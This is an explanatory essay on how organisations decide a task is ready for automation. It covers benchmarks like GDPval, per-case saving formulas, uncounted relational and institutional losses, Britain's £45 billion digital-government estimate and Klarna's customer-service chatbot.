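# What organisations leave out when they decide a task is ready for automation

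## How an organisation decides that a task is ready for a machine

Automation means moving a task from a person to a machine. Machines took over parts of the work of weavers, telephone operators and bank tellers, and since about 2023 firms and public bodies have been moving office work to language models, which are programs that read and write text and can now also operate other software. Before the move, somebody has to judge that the machine is good enough. The criteria for that judgement make up a readiness test, and in most organisations they amount to accuracy, speed and cost.

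The decision usually has five steps. An analyst divides a job into tasks, tests the machine's accuracy on one or more of them, counts the cases that arrive in a year, compares the cost per case for a person and for the machine, and writes a business case, a document that justifies a change by weighing its expected costs and benefits. Anything left out at an early step is also missing from the later ones. For example, if nobody records that the receptionist also calms angry visitors, the cost comparison will omit that work.

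### Dividing the job

Economists have long treated work as a collection of separate tasks, some of which new technology shifts from people to machines. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) reviews this task-based approach. In practice, the list of tasks comes from a job description or from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. Some analysts then give each task an exposure score, an estimate of how much of it current AI could do, as the British government's advisers did for the savings estimate in the next section.

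A job is a task bundle, a set of different tasks that one person happens to combine, and the written description seldom covers all of them. A hidden task is useful work that the person does but the description omits. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI on professional work, surveyed 227 investment analysts, management consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. Core activities took 47% of it, so a machine that mastered all of them would still cover less than half of the working week. The rest went on learning, administration, communications, meetings and time that the respondents called non-productive. Some of that time is surely wasted, but some of it may help clients come to trust a lawyer, and a list of core tasks doesn't help to tell the two apart.

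### Testing the machine against professionals

The best-known public benchmark for the accuracy step is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company OpenAI. It recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations and had them write 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the machine's product with the human one. They were not supposed to know which was which, but the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

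In that first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks. Seven months later, in April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for the new model. OpenAI has since turned to other tests. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for its next models, reports a variant called GDPval-AA, which ranks models against one another and so cannot show how often a model equals a person. *GPT‑6 Astra*, a later OpenAI page for business customers, gives no GDPval score.

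Scores are lower on newer tests with longer or messier work, but they are rising too. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has 1,490 long tasks in 55 professional fields, and the strongest GPT‑5.6 model scored about 53% on it in July. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the machine's work as readily as the professional's. The best AI system managed 2.5% of the projects when the index began. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 managed 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. (The Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index, gives 15.8% in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*.) On the hardest of these tests, *GDPx*, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel published in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where they expect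 the most AI revenue, among them chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance, so a ministry or an insurer can learn little from that 12%.

Much of the spread in scores comes from how completely the task is specified. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) tested 12 junior accountants on simplified, well-defined accounting tasks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The sample is tiny, and the publisher, Mercor, runs a marketplace for the experts who build such tests, but neither fact easily explains so wide a gap. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, so that GPT‑5 had to work out for itself where to find the data and what form the answer should take, and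 it did worse. In an office, somebody has to supply that missing context, so the machine's accuracy score partly reflects how well that person briefed it.

GDPval's scope matters even more for a readiness test because the researchers excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. Yet the 44 occupations include registered nurses, social workers, customer service representatives and hotel concierges. A high score for nurses therefore covers the care plan but not the conversation with the patient on which the plan was based. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that most jobs involve more than tasks one can write down. *Agents' Last Exam* makes a bolder claim, that models that saturate its tests will have reached "a level sufficient for real industrial adoption",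 which holds if the tests cover everything the employer was paying for.

### What the people who deploy agents look for

Few organisations publish their readiness tests. The closest thing to a survey of them is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which covers people who build AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. It is based on 20 team interviews and 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems already in use or on trial with real users. When asked why they had built the agent, 80% of those who answered named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named a reduction in risk.

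The researchers attribute this to time being easy to measure. A team can time a task with and without the agent, but it needs a long period of checking to show that risk has fallen. One team's agent prepares requests to insurers for approval of medical treatment, and the team learns whether a request was any good only later, through lost money or a patient's delayed approval.

Despite the emphasis on productivity, only 39% compared the agent with an existing alternative, such as older software or human staff, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. In one personnel department, the agent had replaced a mixture of people and programs, so it was hard to say what to compare it with. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no standard set of test questions with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. Technical performance,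 which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of builders, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

These answers come from engineers whom the researchers found through a technical conference, an online course and professional networks. A finance director or a head of customer service might rank things differently. The study also describes 2025, before several of the jumps in capability described above. Still, engineers usually choose the numbers that reach the finance director, and these mostly measure time. Most of the systems were cases of augmentation, in which the machine helps a person who still does the task or makes the decision. In 68% of the systems, a person intervened within ten steps. Cost comparisons often leave out that person's time.

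### The saving per case

Patwardhan and colleagues show how much the omission can distort. Counting only what it costs to run the model, GPT‑5 did a GDPval task 474 times more cheaply than an expert. They then assumed that an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task whenever the work falls short:

expected cost = model's cost + review cost + (1 − *w*) × expert's cost

Here *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. An expert's own work on a task cost $361 on average, and a review cost $86. With GPT‑5's *w* of 39%, the expected cost is about $307, and the model's cost advantage shrinks from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. With the older GPT‑4o, whose *w* was 12.5%, using the model cost more than having the expert do the task. Putting GPT‑5.5's 84.9% into the same formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the cost to roughly $141, most of it for the review,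 which puts pressure on managers to stop reviewing.

For a routine task with many similar cases, a simpler formula captures the usual business case:

saving per case = (human cost − machine cost) + cost of an error × (human error rate − machine error rate) − fixed cost ÷ number of cases

The fixed cost covers buying, adapting and maintaining the system, and it stays the same whatever the volume. Suppose an office handles 100,000 cases a year, and each costs £6 when a person does it and £0.50 when the machine does. People get 2% of cases wrong and the machine gets 3% wrong. Each error costs £50 to put right, and the fixed cost is £200,000 for the year. The machine saves £5.50 a case in running costs, but its extra errors cost £0.50 a case (1% of £50) and the fixed cost adds £2 a case. The net saving is £3 a case, or £300,000 a year.

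Some inputs matter far more than others:

| Change to the example | Saving per case |
|---|---|
| None | £3.00 |
| Machine errs as often as people (2%) | £3.50 |
| Machine makes no errors | £4.50 |
| An error costs £350 instead of £50 | £0 |
| 40,000 cases a year instead of 100,000 | £0 |

In the example, the business case succeeds even though the machine is worse than the staff, and it would do so until the machine's error rate reached 9%. Volume matters more. Of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 43% served only hundreds of users, and at that scale the fixed cost can cancel out the saving. The cost of an error is the least reliable input, because an average hides rare disasters. Professionals who re-examined the GDPval tasks that GPT‑5 had lost marked about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and the researchers acknowledge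 that their cost formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes. In the example, a single extra £300,000 mistake wipes out the year's saving.

More elaborate models have the same basic structure. Banerjee and Singh add a charge for risk, covering reliability, legal compliance and reputation, to the cost of both the person and the machine, and they spread the machine's fixed cost over every place that uses it. In their model, two equally capable systems can lead to opposite decisions if one is riskier or more expensive to install. But the model finds the cheapest arrangement for the organisation, so it includes a loss to the public, or to a customer with nowhere else to go, only if that loss becomes a cost to the organisation.

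The organisation then converts time into jobs in its business case. If each of the 100,000 cases takes a quarter of an hour, they add up to 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time equivalents, where one is the work a full-time employee does in a year (here 1,650 hours). This calculation covers only one task, but when 15 people leave, the organisation also loses their work on other tasks.

An uncounted loss is anything lost in the switch to a machine that the formula leaves out. In the example, an uncounted loss of £3 a case would cancel the saving, so £3 is the break-even value. The organisation can't price a friendly voice exactly, but it need only judge whether the loss is plausibly above or below £3. Because that figure is an average, the saving also disappears if one caller in twenty loses something worth £60 and the other nineteen lose nothing. In that case the office could keep people for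 the one caller and let the machine serve the rest, provided it can tell them apart.

### The doorman and the nurse

The best-known story about uncounted losses is the one behind the "doorman fallacy", a term that Rory Sutherland, a British advertising executive, coined in his 2019 book *Alchemy*. Gediminas Lipnickas, a marketing lecturer, retells it in Stuff. A consultant mistakes a hotel doorman's most visible task, opening the door, for his whole job, and concludes that an automatic door could do it for less. The doorman also hails taxis, discourages unwelcome visitors, recognises regular guests and makes the hotel look expensive.

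The story is weak evidence. The software writer Mike Amundsen describes a Chicago hotel that installed automatic doors and found its lobby colder and its taxis scarcer, but he gives neither the hotel's name nor any figures. People can also use the fallacy to defend any job, since nobody can disprove an intangible benefit. The break-even value partly solves this problem. Anyone who says the doorman is worth keeping has to claim that his unlisted work is worth more per guest than the automatic door saves, and the hotel can check bookings, room rates and complaints to judge whether that is plausible.

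The doorman's unlisted work also mixes hidden tasks with relational value, which is what people gain from dealing with another person, such as being heard, helped, reassured or recognised. Hailing taxis is a hidden task, and once somebody notices it, the hotel can give it to the front desk or an app. Being recognised by a person is an example of relational value. When a nurse rings a patient to say that a test result is normal, a text message would carry the same information, but the call may reassure the patient in a way the text would not.

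The sociologist Allison Pugh, who has studied this kind of work most closely, interviewed and observed doctors, teachers, therapists, chaplains and hairdressers, among others, for *The Last Human Job* (2024). Their jobs share what she calls "connective labour", the work of understanding another person and showing that understanding, so that the person feels seen. In her account, this often helps to get the job done. Pupils work harder for a teacher who knows them, and patients who trust their doctor reveal the fact needed for a diagnosis. She also found that scripts, checklists and data entry had left less room for this work well before any machine replaced it. This weakens the usual defence of human service, because a machine may be replacing a rushed nurse who reads from a screen. Pugh considers engineers' other arguments too, that a machine is better than nothing for someone who cannot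 get an appointment and that some people would sooner admit something shameful to a device that will not judge them.

Firms rarely measure any of this. IESE Insight's *Keeping work human and relational in the age of AI*, from a Spanish business school, proposes surveying staff trust before and after a system arrives and measuring how willing employees are to overrule it. These measures cover relations inside the firm, and a hotel would need equivalent ones for guests. The article's claim that managers who take this seriously see results within three to six months is based on its author's own experience.

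Institutional value is what an organisation or the public keeps because people do the work: accountability, lawful procedure, skill, memory and a fallback when systems fail. A parent who disputes a school mark can ask the teacher who gave it to explain it, and teachers can still mark when the software is down. Neither benefit shows up in the cost of marking an essay. Unlike reassurance, institutional value can disappear without anyone noticing until they need it, as when a parent disputes a mark and finds nobody to ask.

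### Faults and losses

When an organisation automates a task, the machine may do it badly, or it may do it well and still leave out something the person did. Critics of automation tend to conflate these problems. Lipnickas discusses the doorman alongside Taco Bell, the American fast-food chain, which installed voice ordering in its drive-throughs and then reconsidered after complaints and videos of its glitches. A better machine would fix the misheard orders. The hotel's automatic door already opens every time, but it does not recognise regular guests.

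One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the machine does the task as written without error, and then ask whether anyone is still worse off. In the example, perfect accuracy raises the saving in the formula from £3 to £4.50, which gives the organisation a better reason to automate, but the guest's uncounted loss stays the same. Losses from hidden tasks also remain, because a machine that opens doors perfectly still doesn't call a taxi, although the hotel can repair that loss by giving the task to someone else.

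The difference between a fault that can be removed and a loss that remains matters more as models improve. An objection based on errors does not hold for long when a score can go from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months, and an organisation that withdrew a machine because of its errors has good reason to try the next one. Better scores do not remove an objection based on relational or institutional value, though it can turn out to be false, since people may not miss the human or may prefer the machine. Some organisations try to score such values before they decide, as a bank's laboratory does in one of the later cases. The cases that follow are classified by whether they involve a removable fault or a remaining loss, and several involve both.

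## How Britain arrived at £45 billion of savings from digital government

In January 2025 the British government announced that it could gain more than £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of all public spending, by moving services online and automating paperwork. The figure comes from the *State of digital government review* (2025), a survey of the state's computer systems by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Analysts estimated which tasks machines could take over and scaled up the savings, without testing machines on those tasks. No department had tried automation on anything like that scale.

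DSIT described the £45 billion as "unrealised savings and productivity benefits". Savings, which officials call cashable, leave money in the budget. Productivity benefits let staff get more done for the same money, but leave none over to spend elsewhere.

### The parts of the estimate

DSIT gave the breakdown in April 2025 in reply to a House of Lords question, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). It attributed £36 billion to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £6 billion to reducing fraud through digital checks. The parts come to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. A "sizable proportion" of the savings would be cashable. The reasoning behind the two smaller parts is familiar. The tax authority takes about 100,000 calls a day and the driver licensing agency handles 45,000 letters, and a web form costs less than either.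 But automating routine tasks accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total.

In a later answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan explained that DSIT had analysed 350,000 roles using Civil Service data and scaled the result up to the whole public sector workforce. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, had told a Commons committee that the original analysis covered central government, the NHS and the police, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. On either account, DSIT estimated the savings for teachers and council planners from people in other jobs.

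The main input was the share of time that each grade spends on routine work. The news outlet POLITICO obtained these shares through freedom of information requests, and Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports them. Administrative assistants, the most junior grade, spend 62% of their time on routine work, executive officers 48% and senior civil servants 0%. The article also gives 43% for senior executive officers and 23% for higher executive officers, one grade below them. These two figures may be swapped, since the others fall with rank.

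From these descriptions, the calculation for each grade appears to be:

saving = number of staff × average pay × routine share × share of routine work that a machine can do

An administrative assistant on £25,000 would contribute £15,500 to the savings estimate if the last factor were 100%. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), its chair, Chi Onwurah, said DSIT had told the committee that the factor was 100%.

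Clark's note to the committee called £36 billion the lower, conservative estimate and gave an upper bound of £72 billion. If £72 billion is the value of automating every routine task, then £36 billion amounts to automating half of them, which is much easier to defend. Outsiders could not tell whether this was the case because the model was unpublished. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy gains early on, followed by many projects in which a year and a half of investment might bring a saving of 1%.

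The £45 billion also leaves out the cost of the systems, which the saving formula in the previous section subtracts. DSIT said that the gains would need substantial investment and that it was still working out how much.

### Scoring tasks for exposure

Economists have a more transparent way to estimate how much of a job AI could do. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock asked whether access to a language model would cut the time needed for each task in O\*NET, the US task database, by at least half without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both answered, and the researchers combined the answers into a score for each occupation. Most later studies of task exposure copy or adapt this rubric.

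The rubric measures speed. Suppose an official takes two hours to answer a complaint without the tool and one hour with it. The task counts as exposed, but the official still spends an hour on it. A post made up entirely of such tasks would be 100% exposed and would still need half of a full-time official's hours.

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of how others use these numbers, explains how narrow they are. The scores describe what a language model could do in early 2023, for American occupations split into separate tasks, and they count time saved on work whose output somebody can check. Eloundou et al. acknowledged these limits, but people who quote the scores don't always mention them. Putting a nervous witness at ease produces no output to check, so it has no obvious place in the scoring rubric.

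### Scoring the Civil Service

The most detailed public analysis of the British case, *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, August 2026), used job adverts instead of a standard list of occupations. It also changed the definition, scoring each task from 0 to 1 by the share of its content that current AI could perform. This score is closer to a measure of replacement than of speed.

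Ledingham and colleagues collected 283,484 Civil Service vacancies from 2018 to 2026 and used a language model to split them into 2.7 million tasks. Eight models scored each task for exposure, and the researchers averaged the scores. They gave more weight to tasks near the top of an advert, assuming that adverts list the main duties first. They then reweighted the adverts to match the actual workforce of 491,710 full-time equivalents and multiplied each post's salary by its average score. The total was £7.5 billion, or 36% of the £21.1 billion salary bill. The researchers stress that this figure measures exposed work, not realised savings.

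The £36 billion in DSIT's estimate is larger than the Civil Service salary bill, so much of it has to come from hospitals, schools, police forces and councils, where a lot of the work happens face to face. According to Clark's note, AI could cut baseline spending by 31%. If that baseline resembles a pay bill, DSIT was assuming that nearly all exposed work would become savings.

Ledingham and colleagues sorted the posts into four groups, according to how high the scores were on average and how much they varied between tasks:

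| Pattern of scores within the post | Full-time equivalents | Average score | Exposed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on nearly every task | 30,730 | 0.48 | £0.60bn |
| High on average, but uneven | 92,197 | 0.47 | £1.58bn |
| Low on average, with a few high tasks | 92,053 | 0.35 | £1.24bn |
| Low on nearly every task | 276,730 | 0.32 | £4.12bn |

More than half of the exposed pay is in the last group, where about a third of each post is exposed, and Ledingham and colleagues expect little change there. Only the first group, about 6% of the workforce, offers much of a case for removing whole jobs. The possible saving in that group is larger than its exposed pay, because a department that leaves a vacancy unfilled saves the full salary. The group's salaries total £1.23 billion. The group sizes are rough, because the researchers chose the boundaries themselves and about a sixth of the workforce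 lies close to one.

The study poses the greatest difficulty for DSIT's use of grades, because a post's grade is a poor guide to the tasks it contains. Differences between tasks within the same post account for 65.3% of the variance in scores (their spread around the average), while profession and grade together account for 4.0%. Average scores by grade range only from 0.30 to 0.37, whereas DSIT's routine shares range from 0% to 62%. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a language model can draft an unusual briefing for a director as well as a standard letter for a clerk. That difference in definitions is itself a reason not to use routine work as a proxy for what AI can do.

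Job adverts are written to attract applicants, and in the researchers' experience they tend to leave out dull administrative tasks. Those tasks would have scored high, so leaving them out makes the exposed share too low. Adverts also leave out hidden tasks, such as knowing whom to ring when a payment goes missing, and this probably makes the exposed share too high.

Exposure does seem to be related to hiring. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a typical group of posts had 10.4% fewer job adverts if its average exposure score was one standard deviation higher. Ledingham and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall, and they had no data on which departments were using it.

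They also simulated what might happen to the time that AI frees, by asking a language model to redesign 10,000 posts that combined high-scoring and low-scoring tasks. About two-thirds of the tasks that replaced automated ones consisted of reviewing or checking AI output. Where hours were left over, the model filled them mostly with routine reporting and monitoring, such as keeping trackers and writing regular summaries. In the redesigned posts, administration fell from 30% to 24.6% of working time, and checking and assurance rose from 8.7% to 14.5%.

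The tasks that filled the spare hours scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.41 for the tasks the posts had kept, so the model was moving people from one kind of automatable work to another. When the researchers instructed it to add only work that AI could not already do well, the share of added tasks that involved direct contact with people rose from about 23% to 44%. Managers may do better than the model, and none has reviewed its redesigns. Still, the result suggests that freed time may not go to work with the public unless somebody asks for that.

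### One advert, task by task

Ledingham and colleagues follow one advert through the whole process. It is for a senior executive officer in human resources, who deals with the people who use a department's workforce statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found six tasks in it:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6's score | Average of eight models | Assumed hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on staffing | 0.6 | 0.68 | 11.25 |
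| Engaging with stakeholders | 0.2 | 0.28 | 8.44 |
| Acting as the contact point for customers | 0.2 | 0.31 | 6.33 |
| Communicating with senior leaders | 0.2 | 0.26 | 4.75 |
| Finding out what automated tools people need | 0.3 | 0.45 | 3.56 |
| Designing and building those tools | 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.67 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's six scores average 0.33. If the post paid £40,000 and each task took the same time, about £13,300 of the pay would count as exposed. Using the average of all eight models and weighting the tasks by the assumed hours raises the score to 0.44 and the exposed pay to about £17,800, a third more for the same job.

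The department saves neither sum while it keeps the post, because it still pays the full £40,000. Using the lower score, it gains about 12 hours a week of the officer's time. If it abolishes the post, it saves the whole £40,000, three times the exposed pay, but the other £26,700 was paying for work that the model rated as mostly needing a person. Of that £26,700, £16,000 was for the three tasks that consist of contact with people.

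Nobody has automated that contact, and it disappears only because it was part of the same job as the reports. A manager elsewhere in the department who used to ring one person to ask why sick leave had jumped now receives only a report. The manager may cope, may stop asking, or may ring another official, whose extra hours will not show up in the business case. The contact would be lost even if the reports were flawless.

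A department with three such posts could do better by removing one and sharing its contact work between the two people who stay. The exposed third of each job would then add up to one salary saved. Ledingham and colleagues caution that merging posts assumes work can pass between people without loss, when knowledge often belongs to a particular person or team.

In the simulation, the officer kept the job. The officer's team of eight had to lose one post, and Claude Opus 5.5 cut one of two data analysts who spent most of their week on reporting and dashboards. It kept two of the analysts' tasks for a person because they depended on trust and negotiation. The officer lost the reporting task and gained 11 hours of other work, including seven hours of checking AI-generated reports, signing off sensitive figures and explaining anomalies.

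### How much the scores depend on the scorer

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, used three newer models to apply Eloundou's rubric to identical tasks. Pairs of models gave the same label to as few as 57% of the tasks, and average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%. Purely as an illustration, applying those averages to the Civil Service salary bill gives between £3 billion and £10.8 billion of exposed pay. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as seriously threatened and another rated 51%. Yin and colleagues also call the method circular, because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring.

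A better rubric can reduce the disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores the same American task list by a different criterion, how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by trial and error, and three recent models produced occupation scores that correlated at about 0.97. Scores also depend on the wording of the instructions, and fell by 13% on average when Ledingham and colleagues removed the numbered bands from theirs.

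Models that agree on the order of jobs can still differ widely on how high those jobs score. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) puts the share of British jobs that score above 0.5 at anything from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The paper therefore uses only each job's rank. Ranks are enough to study which workers are more exposed than others, but a savings estimate also needs the level of exposure, because a rank can't be multiplied by a salary.

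Averaging the scores of eight models, as Ledingham and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. The models' average scores correlated at 0.89 with the average scores of 15 specialists on 71 of the same tasks, although the specialists disagreed a good deal among themselves. Older versions of two of the models scored tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors. On a £21.1 billion salary bill, a difference of 0.1 is worth £2.1 billion, so an estimate of this sort is out of date within a year or two, and most likely too low.

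The models' scores differed most on clerical tasks in junior posts, many of them in the courts. About half the models scored such a task near zero and the rest scored it high, depending on whether they treated the task as requiring someone to be physically present. DSIT's estimate assigns the largest shares of routine work to the junior grades, so the scores vary most where the government expects the most automation.

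### What workers think of their own tasks

None of these scores measures what workers think of their work. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all. Five questions, based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", measured how pointless a task felt. One asked whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it.

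The more pointless a task felt, the more people wanted AI to do it. When pointlessness was one standard deviation higher, the wish to hand the task over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought such tasks needed less of their own involvement. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording vital signs less so.

These ratings add a second criterion alongside exposure. If two tasks both score 0.6, but staff would gladly lose one and value the other, a sensible department starts with the first. Ratings like these may also show which tasks the rest of a job depends on, which an outside scorer can't see from a job description.

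But workers judge a task from their own position. They tended to find processing loan applications and preparing legal documents pointless, for example, though these matter a great deal to the borrower and the client. Ghia and colleagues point out that such tasks may serve compliance or accountability, and suggest automating them reliably rather than dropping them.

### Two committees and the 26 minutes

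The Treasury left the £45 billion out of the June 2025 Spending Review, its plan for departmental budgets. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, the minister responsible, replied that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). The efficiency plans that departments published with the review add up to roughly £8–9 billion.

Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Onwurah's committee in October 2025 that the smaller figure was much more reasonable. Most public money goes on salaries and infrastructure, so he thought cashable savings of £45 billion would require large cuts in staff or investment. Service improvements worth that much seemed more achievable to him. When Onwurah asked whether machines could do all routine tasks, Davies answered, "I do not know what a routine task is". He thought working wi-fi and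 laptops that start promptly would often help more in the short term.

In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Rewiring the state* that hype was one of four barriers to digital government, alongside old systems, dependence on a few suppliers and reliance on foreign ones. A summary on the website Beyond The Vote gives the unsupported £45 billion claim as the example of hype.

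Three months earlier, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether the government spends money well, had questioned a smaller figure. The Cabinet Office had told the committee that AI could save 26 minutes per person per day. In a letter, *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the figure "curiously specific" and asked how it was calculated. He presumed that staff had estimated their own savings and doubted that the average was representative. He also asked which tasks and groups the figure covered, and whether the gains would exceed the cost of licences, training, security and maintenance.

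Even if the 26 minutes a day are accurate, they are hard to turn into money. They are about 6% of a 7.4-hour day, and 6% of the Civil Service salary bill is about £1.2 billion a year. But to release one full post, a manager has to combine the time saved by 17 people, who may do different jobs in different buildings. Otherwise each person's work gets slightly easier, which has some value but doesn't reduce the budget.

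The government has said that the £45 billion is a long-term estimate, that £36 billion is the cautious end of the range and that better methods are on the way. Clark promised peer-reviewed findings. DSIT's letters to the Public Accounts Committee in 2026 dealt largely with whether the state could carry out the work. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026) sets out a plan to raise digital staff from 5% to 10% of the Civil Service by 2030. A second letter that month put back the dates for five of the committee's recommendations, partly for lack of resources. In July, the department's top official, Mian (2026), described a coordinated programme of workforce reform and training. The extra specialists may well be necessary, but their pay has to be subtracted from the savings. The government has since moved to abolish DSIT, as Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT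 risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports.

### Testing the "better, quicker" rule

Under the simple readiness test that Keir Starmer set as prime minister, nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital technology or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality". That is hard to argue with for a single task. For example, DSIT's review found caseworkers copying online applications for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, into several older systems by hand, which is work nobody would want to keep.

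The human resources post is a harder test of the rule because none of its six tasks scores 1. Read strictly, the rule releases no whole task. With a pass mark of 0.5, it releases the reports and the tool-building, about 14 hours a week, and leaves 23 hours. A department saves money by removing posts, but the rule applies only to tasks, so it does not determine whether the 14 hours go to the officer's contacts, to checking AI output or towards a cut in posts.

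The rule also requires somebody to define quality for each task. This is fairly easy for a monthly report, which should be accurate and on time. For a conversation with a worried manager, the nearest thing a department can count is whether somebody closed the query. A machine could close the query but help the manager less than a person would.

Accountability is a problem even when software does a task better than a person. One of the tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 added to the officer's week was to be the named person who confirms that published figures on pay and diversity don't identify anyone. Software may already do that check more reliably than an official, or may soon. Under Starmer's rule the task would then pass to the software, and if someone's salary leaked, there would be no official to hold responsible. The rule needs an exception for tasks where somebody has to answer for the result,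 and that exception belongs in purchasing and assessment rules.

The £45 billion also leaves out the time of people outside government. DSIT's review reports that the average adult spends a week and a half each year dealing with bureaucracy, and good online services would shorten that. But some callers would take far longer to fill in a web form than to make a phone call. A department that counted both effects might put some services online even if its own staff saved no time, and keep a telephone line that costs more than it saves.

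## Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, published results from a system already in use, whereas DSIT estimated possible savings. On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI's *Klarna* lists the assistant's first-month results. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Satisfaction scores were on par with those for human agents, and Klarna expected $40 million in extra profit in 2024.

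Klarna's readiness test was a good one. It compared the assistant with people, whereas fewer than four in ten of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with any existing alternative. It measured quality, through satisfaction and repeat contacts, as well as speed. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in the CBS News interview *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the key metric was whether the assistant made fewer mistakes than people "on average". Klarna also wanted the assistant's mistakes to be less severe.

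### The work of 700 agents

Those agents worked for outside suppliers. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had needed about 3,000 of them on average and now needed a little over 2,000. The assistant therefore took two-thirds of the chats, but the number of agents needed fell by less than a third. Phone calls and emails may explain part of the gap, but the assistant was probably also taking the shortest chats.

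The reported times support the same conclusion. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had taken an agent 11 minutes, the month's chats would have needed about 3,070 agents working 1,650 hours a year, more than Klarna used for all its customer service. The work of 700 agents amounts to only two and a half minutes per conversation. Either customers had spent most of the 11 minutes waiting, or agents had been answering several people at once. Klarna therefore saved two or three minutes of paid work per conversation, though the customer saved about nine minutes.

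The assistant's results also looked better because Klarna started from a low base. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski admitted the company had not been especially good at phone menus and FAQ pages. A clear help page would probably have prevented some of the 2.3 million conversations, and March suggests that this is why other companies have struggled to match Klarna's results.

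### A break-even value of $1.45

At 2.3 million conversations a month, the assistant would handle 27.6 million a year. A saving of $40 million would then be about $1.45 a conversation, and an uncounted loss of the same size would cancel it.

The $1.45 depends on several assumptions:

- **Twelve months at the first month's volume.** The assistant had already been live for a month when Klarna announced the results, and the $40 million was for 2024, so about 11 months is more accurate. That raises the figure to $1.58. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a podcast page from an investment firm, gives the saving as about $40 million a year, which fits the simpler calculation.
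- **No running costs still to subtract.** Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. If that leaves out the cost of the assistant, and the assistant cost, say, 20 cents a conversation, the break-even value falls to $1.25.
- **Every conversation replaced a human one.** If the assistant passed a quarter of them to a person, the saving on each of the others would be $1.93.

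The saving per conversation is still roughly a dollar or two, which is small when the conversation concerns a debt. The average customer owed Klarna $124 in mid-2026, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The saving would disappear if, in one of every 86 conversations, the assistant wrongly told a customer to pay that sum for returned goods, on top of any such mistakes that people would have made.

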